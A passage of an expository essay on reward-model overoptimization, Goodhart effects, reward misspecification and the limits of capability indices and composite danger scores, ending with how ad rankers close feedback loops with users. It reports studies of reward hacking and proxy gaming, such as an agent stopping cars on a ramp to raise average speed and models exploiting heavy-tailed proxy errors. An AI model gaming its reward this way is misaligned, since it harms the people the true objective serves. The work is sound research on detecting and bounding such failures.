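A change with a small KL divergence can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent's chance of deleting its user's backups rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, while the relative odds of everything else stay the same. The KL divergence is then about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two answers. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes add KL divergence without affecting either score, while tiny but well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially. The model with the verbal tic has a far higher KL divergence than the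 one that deletes backups, so KL divergence can't rank models by danger.

KL divergence is much more useful when the method stays the same. In the Gao experiments, it gave smooth trends across proxy sizes. Language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, even though the larger one started out writing better answers. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. An engineer who has settled on a method and a proxy could reasonably use KL divergence to decide when to stop.

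Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning matched more closely when compared by proxy score than by KL divergence, although early in training reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gold score. But a proxy score has meaning only relative to one scoring model, so it can't be used to compare, say, an ad ranker with a trading program.

Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to exhibit adversarial Goodhart, in which the optimized model manipulates the proxy. They warn that their curves may not hold for more capable models, so the smooth trends are poor evidence about agents that can work out how they are scored.

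### How much optimization a proxy can support

In the original experiments, more training data for the proxy improved the gold score, but the effect on α and β was untidy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a simpler rule. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. If the proxy learns from M comparisons between answers, and K is the limit on KL divergence, the average improvement in true reward is at most

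$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the braces reflects how much information the proxy can contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The most anyone can do with the data is pick the best of those answers. Once K exceeds the second term, the bound stops rising, and further optimization risks making the answers worse.

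For example, if p = 0.01, the second term is about 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and about 8.7 with 300,000. A KL divergence of 6 nats is therefore well past the useful limit with 600 comparisons but comfortably within it with 300,000, even if the optimizer is the same. Collecting more comparisons also has sharply diminishing returns, since 500 times as many less than doubles the possible improvement.

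Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and tested them on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. The square root is therefore hard to confirm at that size, though the evidence for it was clearer with the larger proxies. On either curve, the peak grows very slowly with data.

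The same rule fitted an idealized version of reinforcement learning, in which the researchers reweighted sampled answers by their proxy scores without training a model. The result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that real training uses far more KL divergence.

Overoptimization can happen without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this and related methods also get worse at high KL divergence, sometimes before the first pass through the training data ends.

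*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point at which optimization turns harmful for a given method and proxy. It proves that, for best-of-n sampling and several similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout as optimization increases or turns around exactly once. The turn can go either way, so quality can fall at first and then recover. The paper's procedure for finding the threshold uses true scores as well as proxy scores, so someone first has to judge a set of answers without relying on the proxy.

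The theorem allows any bounded true reward, which is too broad to guarantee a single threshold, even for one method and one proxy. Suppose the bottom 60% of answers by proxy score are good, those between the 98th percentile and the 99.5th are also good, and all others are worthless. A single random answer is good about 62% of the time. For the best of 10 this drops to 14%, for the best of 100 it climbs back to 47%, and for the best of 1,000 it falls below 1%, so quality changes direction twice. The example is contrived, and the theorem's result does hold for best-of-n sampling if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

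### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to the starting model, where they expect the proxy to be fairly accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

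Suppose the starting model's answers exceed a proxy score of t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A score above 100 million (10⁸) then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability 0.0001, and keep the relative odds the same within each group. The mean proxy score rises by at least 10,000, because 0.0001 × 10⁸ = 10,000. The KL divergence is

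$$0.0001\,\ln\frac{0.0001}{10^{-16}} + 0.9999\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{1-10^{-16}} \approx 0.003 \text{ nats}$$

Picking the better of two answers produces about seventy times as much KL divergence. Going further into the tail requires even less divergence: moving a probability of one in a million onto scores above 10¹⁰ also raises the mean by at least 10,000, but adds only about 0.00003 nats. The general proof works the same way. As t grows, the probability needed for a given rise in the mean shrinks faster than the logarithm of the rarity grows, so the total divergence approaches zero.

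If these enormous scores come from errors in the proxy, the answers may be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but "catastrophic" here means only that the optimization achieves nothing. Their theorem doesn't show whether the rare high-scoring answers do any harm.

The same arithmetic applies to harm, however. Suppose the harm from a starting model's actions exceeds t with probability 1/t². A KL divergence of only 0.003 nats from that model could then raise the expected harm by 10,000. If harm followed a normal distribution, the square-root bound would limit the rise to about 8% of a standard deviation. A rule that treats every model below some KL divergence as safe therefore relies on an assumption about how likely the worst outcomes are, and that assumption is hard to check because those outcomes are rare.

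The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase the proxy score and the KL divergence together, and that true quality might improve too. If training instead holds KL divergence at a fixed target, they think quality is likely to end up near its starting level. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

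They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random strings of text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text didn't find anything useful to an optimizer. Using the best string 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, enough to pick the best of over a million answers, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

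Light tails leave a puzzle, because the gold scores in the Gao experiments still fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality aren't independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. Selecting for extremely high scores then mostly finds middling answers with lucky errors. However high the required score, the average quality of the selected answers levels off. (The paper puts the limit at 0, the overall average. Working it through gives one standard deviation above average, but quality stops improving either way.)

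Capping the proxy to make it light-tailed may be a fine fix for a chatbot, but it is riskier where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward loses its incentive to avoid huge losses. The newer scaling rule doesn't resolve this problem because its proof assumes normally distributed rewards.

### Abrupt changes as systems become more capable

So far the main variable has been how hard someone optimizes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the system's capability. They trained agents on nine proxies across four simulations (road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game), mainly varying the size of the neural network. For five of the proxies, larger networks did worse by the true objective. In four of those cases, three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation, the decline came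 with an abrupt change in behaviour.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that were supposed to merge onto a highway. Its proxy objective was the average speed of all cars, while the true objective included short journeys. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the traffic a little, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the many cars on the highway move faster and left anyone in the stopped cars stuck.

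The COVID case is harder to judge. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They did worse on the true objective only because, unlike the proxy, it included the political cost of acting before the public could see a problem. In the Atari game, by contrast, larger networks trained on a proxy that rewarded survival without shooting also got higher true scores.

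A single danger threshold would require these shifts to happen at about the same level of capability everywhere, and the results give little support for that. Five of the nine proxies produced no abrupt shift in the range tested, although Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. For several tasks, they also selected a trusted network, one whose behaviour people had found acceptable. In the merging scenario, this network had two layers of 16 units under one proxy and a single layer of four units under another. The difference hints that a safe size depends on the proxy even in the same scenario, although these sizes aren't the points at which behaviour shifted.

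Network size is also only one kind of capability. In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same size and gave the agent finer control over its acceleration. The proxy score stayed roughly constant while the true score fell, so anyone tracking only the proxy score would have missed the decline.

The later work on language models doesn't show whether such shifts also occur in them. Aouad and colleagues found smooth trends across three sizes of proxy, but every answer came from the same language model. Khalaf and colleagues likewise analyse stronger selection from a fixed starting model. Gao did vary the size of the language model and found no jump, but two sizes are too few to rule one out.

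Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour by measuring how far a network's actions had moved from those of the trusted network. One of their measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. It was higher for a problematic network than for an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic bottleneck, 53% in the merging task with average speed as the proxy, and 45% in the COVID simulation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other measures did better on some of these tasks, but each of the three they reported fell below 60% on at least one.

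## AlphaGo, general-purpose models and indices of general ability

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It had learned from professional games and from playing against itself. Go has more possible games than the universe has atoms, so playing at this level takes a lot of optimization. Suppose AlphaGo makes 100 moves in a game and only one option in 250 is good enough each time. Random play would match it about once in 2⁸⁰⁰ games, so its performance measures about 800 bits, compared with 40 for the language-model agent's plan in the invented comparison.

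All of those bits go into placing stones on a board. A version of AlphaGo that played perfectly would win more games but still have no way to affect anything else. Comparing its skill with people's doesn't measure danger either. AlphaGo, which could outplay any human at Go, would get the same rating as a far more dangerous program that could outdo any human at breaking into computers.

Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* draws a design proposal from the same observation, suggesting that very powerful optimizers could be safe if they optimized only within a limited domain, much as electricity stays within wires. This is still a hypothesis, though Dovetail speculates that systems theory could make it precise. Dovetail also notes that some systems may stay within a domain only temporarily. AlphaGo's limits are easy to trust because engineers connected it only to a Go board, which has more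 to do with its setting than with how strongly it optimizes.

A narrow optimizer can be dangerous. Urbina and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), took a program that designs drug molecules and changed its scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make them, but designing molecules is a much more dangerous specialty than playing Go.

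### Averaging over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that has breadth built in. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores an agent by its average performance across all computable environments. An environment here is a computer program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with total reward between 0 and 1. The score of an agent π is

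$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces this environment. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. AlphaGo would do very well in the few environments that amount to a game of Go and badly almost everywhere else, and its score would be low.

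Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the best action on that basis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AIXI is uncomputable and serves mainly as a theoretical benchmark. K is uncomputable too, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. But the measure does show that fitting breadth into one number requires deciding how much each environment counts.

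The weights depend on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose the shortest program for a Go environment takes 1,000 bits and the shortest for a driving environment takes 1,010. Go then has 1,024 times the weight of driving. In a language with a road simulator built in, driving might take only 990 bits while Go still takes 1,000, so driving would have 1,024 times the weight of Go. If these were the only two environments, a Go specialist would score higher than a driving specialist in the first language and lower in the second.

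Program lengths in two such languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. For many theoretical purposes, this makes the choice of language unimportant. In universal intelligence, however, the weights depend exponentially on program length, so shortening one program by 20 bits changed the relative weights by a factor of about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any computable way of behaving as close as you like to the maximum or the minimum. The score is near the maximum if the machine gives the most weight to environments that reward exactly that behaviour and permanently punish any departure from it. An agent that always repeats the same action can therefore count as almost maximally intelligent.

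Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, and sensible choices might rank most pairs of agents the same way. But with any machine, the weights reflect how simple an environment is to describe, which has little to do with how much damage an agent could do there. This makes them a poor fit for measuring danger, since a simple puzzle would count for much more than a realistic power grid.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

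A practical index has to use the tests that exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. They cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, which take a series of actions. A plain average of the scores wouldn't work, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, and models tend to get close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years.

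The index instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the framework behind the index. The expected score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

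$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%. If a is 0.3, it should score 95%, so a benchmark with a steep curve quickly becomes too easy as models improve.

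The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Neither does stretching the scale, if the curves are flattened to match. Two points on the scale therefore have to be set by convention. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

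The percentage gap between these values depends on the choice of fixed points, so they don't show that GPT-5 is about 15% more capable. With 30 and 50 as the fixed points, the same data would have put it 67% ahead. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that once a model has a number, people are tempted to say that it is twice as able as another, or that two gaps are equal, whether or not anything about the models justifies this. Equal gaps on the index do have a meaning, but only within its formula, where they imply the same change in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark.

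Small differences in index scores can matter a good deal. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at 142.0, each at a particular reasoning setting. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they scored 8% and 19%.

Like universal intelligence, the index depends on a choice of weights, though the choice is less visible. People make it when they decide which benchmarks to create and which to include. If half the benchmarks tested chess, the index would largely measure chess ability.

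### What one factor captures

The best argument for a single number is that abilities tend to rise together, so the choice of weights might not matter much. Researchers often check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that one component captured about 80% of the variation among the language models studied, and that three captured about 97%. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that the first component captured about 75%.

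Ren and colleagues also compared this component with safety benchmarks. Models with more general capability tended to have more knowledge that would help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. This directly supports using a single number, since it links general ability to dangerous knowledge. For someone with time to examine only five of fifty language models, the five with the highest capability scores would be a reasonable choice.

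The index also has some predictive value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capability has risen roughly in a straight line over time, although the statistical model was given no dates. Its capability scores also tracked results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. On its own, the median benchmark explained 62% of the variation in METR's results, less than the combined score did. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but none of them shared more than 13 models with METR's data, so that may be luck.

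Changing the index doesn't necessarily change the conclusions. *Frontier Lag* repeated part of its analysis with a competing index from the company Artificial Analysis, which covered 55% of the papers in the audit. Two of its main results kept the same direction.

More recent figures from Epoch AI give reason to be careful with the high percentages. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A correlation of 0.68 is strong, but it means that models' ranks on one benchmark account for about 46% of the variation in their ranks on the other, which leaves room for many exceptions.

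Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. Among people aged 5 to 18, height correlates strongly with vocabulary, mainly because both increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart similarly differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. It says this helps explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ. The general factor may therefore be less informative for deciding which of this year's models to worry about, since they are all nearly the same age.

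Earlier studies didn't agree on how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. A set of tests can reveal how abilities are structured only if it covers most of the relevant ones. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

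A strong general factor is also easy to mistake for evidence of wide-ranging ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies principal component analysis to the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A group of programs would have a strong general factor if the ones that were better at chess were also better at Go, even if none of them could do anything except play board games.

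### Equal scores and unequal danger

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what the main factor leaves out. It compared the components in real benchmark scores with those in random data of the same shape, a standard way to separate structure from noise. One component was large, a second was "borderline significant", and the others looked like noise. The second is the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score highly on it tend to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics.

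The second component may be small, but it is relevant to danger. It is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so a model's general capability doesn't predict where it falls on the second. Two models could have the same general score even though one is better at taking long series of actions with tools and the other is better at geometry. The model that is better at long series of actions seems more worrying, at least if both can use tools. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

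It is harder to find a clean pair of real models with the same index value but different results on dangerous-capability tests, partly because developers run their own tests under their own conditions. One suggestive case is Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day in May 2025. They scored 72.5% and 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but Anthropic applied its stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons only to Opus 4. This is weak evidence, because one benchmark isn't the index, Opus 4 was ahead on several other tests, and Anthropic added the protections as a precaution without having established that the model needed them.

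Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index value of 130 whether someone uses it in a chat window or gives it control of a browser and a company's servers, but it can do damage in the second setting that it can't do in the first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe more generally that agents built on the same model can differ hugely depending on their environment and tools.

AlphaGo, an ad ranker and a trading program have no index value because they can't take the tests. An ad ranker, for example, can't accept a mathematics problem or return an answer. Recording each missing result as a zero would put all three at the bottom of the scale, even though trading programs can move markets. The index therefore can't serve as a common scale for arguments that cover everything from ad rankers to language-model agents, however well it works among language models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index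 (ECI)* presents it as a way to follow trends over longer periods and to avoid relying on one benchmark, and it is a reasonable tool for both purposes.

### Profiles and dominance

One option is to report breadth and strength separately. Morris and colleagues do this in a 2024 proposal that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss, measuring strength as performance relative to skilled adults. On this scheme, AlphaGo is a "virtuoso" at a narrow task, while early chatbots are general but only "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person.

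Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. At level 2, a person has to be ready to take over at any time. At level 4, the system can do everything by itself in certain circumstances.
- Efficacy is how much a system can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is.
- Goal complexity runs from one simple goal, through many subgoals that a system has to balance, to a system that generates goals of its own.
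- Generality runs from a single task to the whole range of human cognitive work.

They call the result an agentic profile and give four examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it acts only inside a simulated game. The Waymo car gets a 4 because it moves through real traffic and often can't undo what it does. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world only through the people who read its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also act through software.

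One system dominates another if it rates at least as high on every property. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car dominates AlphaGo. Any weighted sum of the four ratings with all positive weights puts each of these pairs in the same order, so people can rank them without agreeing on the weights.

Dominance does not rank the other three of the six pairs. The Waymo car is one level above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autonomy and efficacy, equal to it in goal complexity, and one level below it in generality. If we treat the levels as numbers and take a weighted sum, the car comes first unless generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy together. The car also outranks ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, and AlphaGo outranks ChatGPT-3.5 only on autonomy.

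Adding properties usually makes dominance rarer. If ratings were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two systems dominated the other would be 2^(1−k) for k properties, which is 1 in 8 for four and 1 in 512 for ten. Leike and Hutter proved that in the extreme case, where every computable environment counts as a separate property, no way of behaving dominates any other, because whenever two agents act differently, some environment gives more reward to the first and another gives more to the second.

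Language models' ratings on different tests are strongly correlated, which is the case for the general factor. A new model may well beat one from three years earlier on almost every test, and an index with any reasonable weights would then rank the two correctly by ability. The weights matter more when comparing models that are close in ability or systems of different kinds.

Even dominance ranks systems by danger only if every property in the profile makes a system more dangerous. Efficacy probably does, other things being equal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a rough guide to risk. It is less clear that goal complexity does. The Waymo car rates highly on it because it balances reaching the destination against avoiding obstacles, obeying traffic rules and keeping passengers comfortable. A car that pursued only the destination would be much more likely to kill someone, but the Waymo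 car would dominate it because the simpler car would have a lower rating for goal complexity.

The profile also doesn't measure whether a system's proxy matches what people want. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that adding properties such as speed, scale of impact and reversibility might improve their measure of efficacy. Each would help describe danger but would also leave fewer pairs of systems that we can rank by dominance.

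Efficacy itself combines two things in one number. Its table adds a score for the kind of environment (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated by people, 2 for physical) to a score for the degree of control (1 to 3), except that observation-only systems always get 0. A system with limited control in the physical world therefore gets a 3, and so does one with complete control of a simulation, although the second may be unable to hurt anybody. A program that sends orders straight to a stock exchange is hard to classify because it isn't in a simulation, it doesn't handle physical objects, and no person has to act on its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the table as initial guidance whose weights may need adjusting.

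### Composite scores

The simplest way to combine the ratings in a profile into a single number is to add them, which gives the Waymo car 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13, ChatGPT-3.5 10 and AlphaGo 7. But the levels only give an order. Their definitions don't make the step from level 2 to level 3 in generality the same size as the step from 1 to 2. If we relabel levels 3, 4 and 5 of generality as 4.5, 5 and 6, their order is unchanged, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total rises to 14.5, above the car's 14.

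Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, study this problem for concepts such as democracy and biodiversity, which also depend on several things at once. The difficulty is that properties come on different types of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the levels of autonomy.
- An interval scale also gives meaningful gaps but has no natural zero, like temperature in Celsius or the Epoch index.
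- A ratio scale has a natural zero as well, like mass or the money a trading program controls.

They start from an impossibility theorem due to the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya. Suppose the properties fall into at least two groups, and nobody can compare amounts across groups. We might want a method of combining them to meet these conditions:

- It ranks every pair of systems consistently, whatever their ratings.
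- It uses only the ratings.
- A system that rates higher on every property ranks higher overall.
- A small enough change in the ratings never reverses a strict ranking.
- Changing the units, or relabelling levels in the same order, doesn't affect the ranking.
- No single group of properties settles every comparison while the others count for nothing.

The theorem is that no method meets all the conditions. Adding up levels fails the condition about relabelling. Dominance fails the first condition because it leaves some pairs unranked. A third method ranks systems by efficacy and uses the other properties only to break ties, but an arbitrarily small difference in efficacy could outweigh an enormous difference in autonomy.

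Hedden and Nebel argue that this theorem doesn't rule out a composite danger score. Its condition about units seems reasonable because switching from pounds to kilograms shouldn't change a ranking. But the theorem works with bare numbers, and if every number for length doubles, either somebody has switched from inches to half-inches or the objects are twice as long. The first change shouldn't affect a ranking, but there is no general reason why the second shouldn't. If ratings refer to actual amounts, there are many ways to combine them, such as expressing each property as a multiple of a reference amount and adding the results.

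They don't recommend any particular method, and the reference amounts in that example work just like weights, because someone still has to decide how much money counts for as much as a given rise in ability. For a concept like democracy, this may be partly a matter of judgment. For danger, the definition settles it in principle, since the right weights are the ones that make the composite track expected harm. Finding them would take data on the harm, including catastrophic harm, done by many systems with different profiles, and nobody has such data.

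An existing proposal illustrates the practical problems. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, defines ten ratings between 0 and 1, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools and economic output. The composite is a weighted geometric mean:

$$C = \left(\prod_x x^{w_x}\right)^{1/W}$$

where W is the sum of the weights. Self-revision, which is improvement that a system makes to itself, has a weight of 1.5. Embodiment, the ability to act through a robot, has 0.5, and the other eight have 1 each. A geometric mean penalizes lopsided systems on purpose. With 0.9 on nine ratings and 0.1 on self-revision, a system scores about 0.65. With 0 on self-revision it scores 0, the same as a system that can't do anything.

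This is a serious defect in a measure of danger. An agent that could plan well, use many tools and run for days without supervision would score 0 if it never improved itself. Chojecki describes the two lowest levels of autonomous AI, scripted office automation and basic language-model agents, as having zero self-revision, so both score 0 on the composite.

For robots, the embodiment rating includes a safety score, and a single critical incident, such as a severe injury, sets that score to 0. This makes the embodiment rating 0, and the whole composite with it. A robot that has badly hurt someone therefore gets the lowest possible score. That makes sense for Chojecki's purpose, which was to measure how well an autonomous system performs, but anyone who read the index as a scale of danger would wrongly rank that robot among the least dangerous.

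The ranking also depends on the anchors chosen for each rating. Chojecki converts raw results to the 0-to-1 range using a lower anchor, usually the performance of a good single language-model agent, and an upper anchor, such as the performance of an expert team. Suppose system X has raw results of 60 and 40 on two equally weighted properties, and system Y has 50 on both. With anchors at 0 and 100, X scores 0.49 and Y scores 0.50. If the lower anchor for the first property rises to 40, X scores 0.37 and Y scores 0.29, so the ranking reverses although neither system has changed. Chojecki advises publishing the anchors and keeping them fixed for a leaderboard period. This makes scores comparable within the period but doesn't show which anchors are right.

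The same paper defines levels that rely less on weights. To reach a level, a system has to meet a separate threshold on each of several ratings and pass other tests, so a high score in one area can't make up for a low one elsewhere. Chojecki also proves that a system at level 3 will eventually reach superintelligence, assuming that every rating below its target keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. Ratings that rise this way must eventually reach their targets, so the proof supports using level 3 as a danger threshold only if real systems satisfy the assumption.

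Better weights wouldn't fix everything, because the right weights for danger probably vary with the setting. For example, access to tools matters much more if nobody is monitoring the system. Hedden and Nebel discuss a similar suggestion about science, that simplicity might count for more in physics than in ecology. They reply that when weights seem to vary like this, the list is usually missing a more basic property. Applied to danger, this would mean adding monitoring, reversibility and whatever else makes the weights vary. A composite built that way might eventually rank systems by danger quite well, but it would measure the optimizer together with its surroundings.

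## Ad rankers and feedback from their users

The people who see the ads are part of an ad ranker's environment, and their reactions become its data. Even very precise measurements of the ranking model could miss this feedback, because it depends on how the platform uses the model and how people respond.

### How an ad reaches the screen

Ad systems narrow down the ads in stages because large models are too slow to run on every ad. Meta (2024) describes a retrieval model that cuts tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand. It arranges the ads in a layered index and searches only the most relevant branches. Larger models then estimate how valuable each remaining ad would be to the user and the advertiser. An ad that retrieval misses can't be shown, even if the later models would have scored it highly.

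*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta makes the later predictions. For each user and ad, a ranking model estimates the probability of a click, a conversion and other responses. It uses the person's past behaviour, the content of the ad, and details such as the time and the device. A large model does much of the work in advance by compressing a long history of the user's actions into 2,048 numbers, which a smaller model later combines with recent actions and the ad. The large model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the user's history as the smaller one. It runs mainly after a conversion, while the smaller one helps to answer trillions of requests a day.

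These predictions go into the auction alongside the advertisers' bids. Meta also includes the quality of the ad and combines all three into one total value, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. If two ads are equally good and the total is the bid times the predicted probability, a $4 bid for a purchase with a 3% chance is worth 12 cents per showing and beats a $10 bid for a purchase with a 1% chance, which is worth 10 cents. A change in predicted probabilities can therefore change who wins even if nobody changes a bid.

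A feed of ordinary posts has no bids, so the platform has to decide what each reaction is worth. X (2026) takes candidates for its "For You" feed from accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole site. A model then predicts the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, watching a video, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$$

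Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −50 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.05, the same as a post with a 5% chance of a like and no chance of a report. X could make the feed very different by changing these weights, without changing the model or the accuracy of its predictions.

Meta's main measure of accuracy is normalized entropy. It starts from the log loss, which penalizes a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and divides the average by the entropy of the overall response rate:

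$$\text{NE} = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat{y}_i)\right]}{-\left[p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]}$$

Here y is 1 if the user responded and 0 otherwise, ŷ is the predicted probability, and p is the share of cases with a response. A model that predicts the average rate for everyone scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Xiong and colleagues treat a drop of 0.02% as statistically significant and large enough to affect revenue measurably. They also found that normalized entropy falls steadily as computation increases, at a rate that depends on the model's inputs. Going from one layer to four lowered it by 0.07 percentage points when the inputs identified ads only by ID number, and by 0.118 points when they also described the ads' content.

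### Where the loop closes

An open-loop controller acts without observing the system it controls, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller uses observations to choose its next action, like a sprinkler with a moisture sensor. An ad ranker has several feedback loops, which run at very different speeds.

| Where the loop closes | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Within a session | The model's inputs | After a view, a click or a purchase |
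| At retraining | The model's parameters | As new records of behaviour arrive |
| In lasting changes to people | What users want and how they respond | Gradually, if at all |

Someone who clicks on an ad for a tent may see more camping equipment at the next request in the same session, although no parameter has changed. The speed of this loop affects accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues gave a model 1,000 past actions per user, an even mix of ad views and conversions worked best. With conversions alone, normalized entropy was 0.105% higher, because people rarely buy things and the model had to rely on older purchases that might no longer reflect what they wanted. With views alone, it was 0.15% higher. A mix of 200 views and 800 conversions did about as well as the even mix, since the 0.01% difference was below the researchers' threshold for significance.

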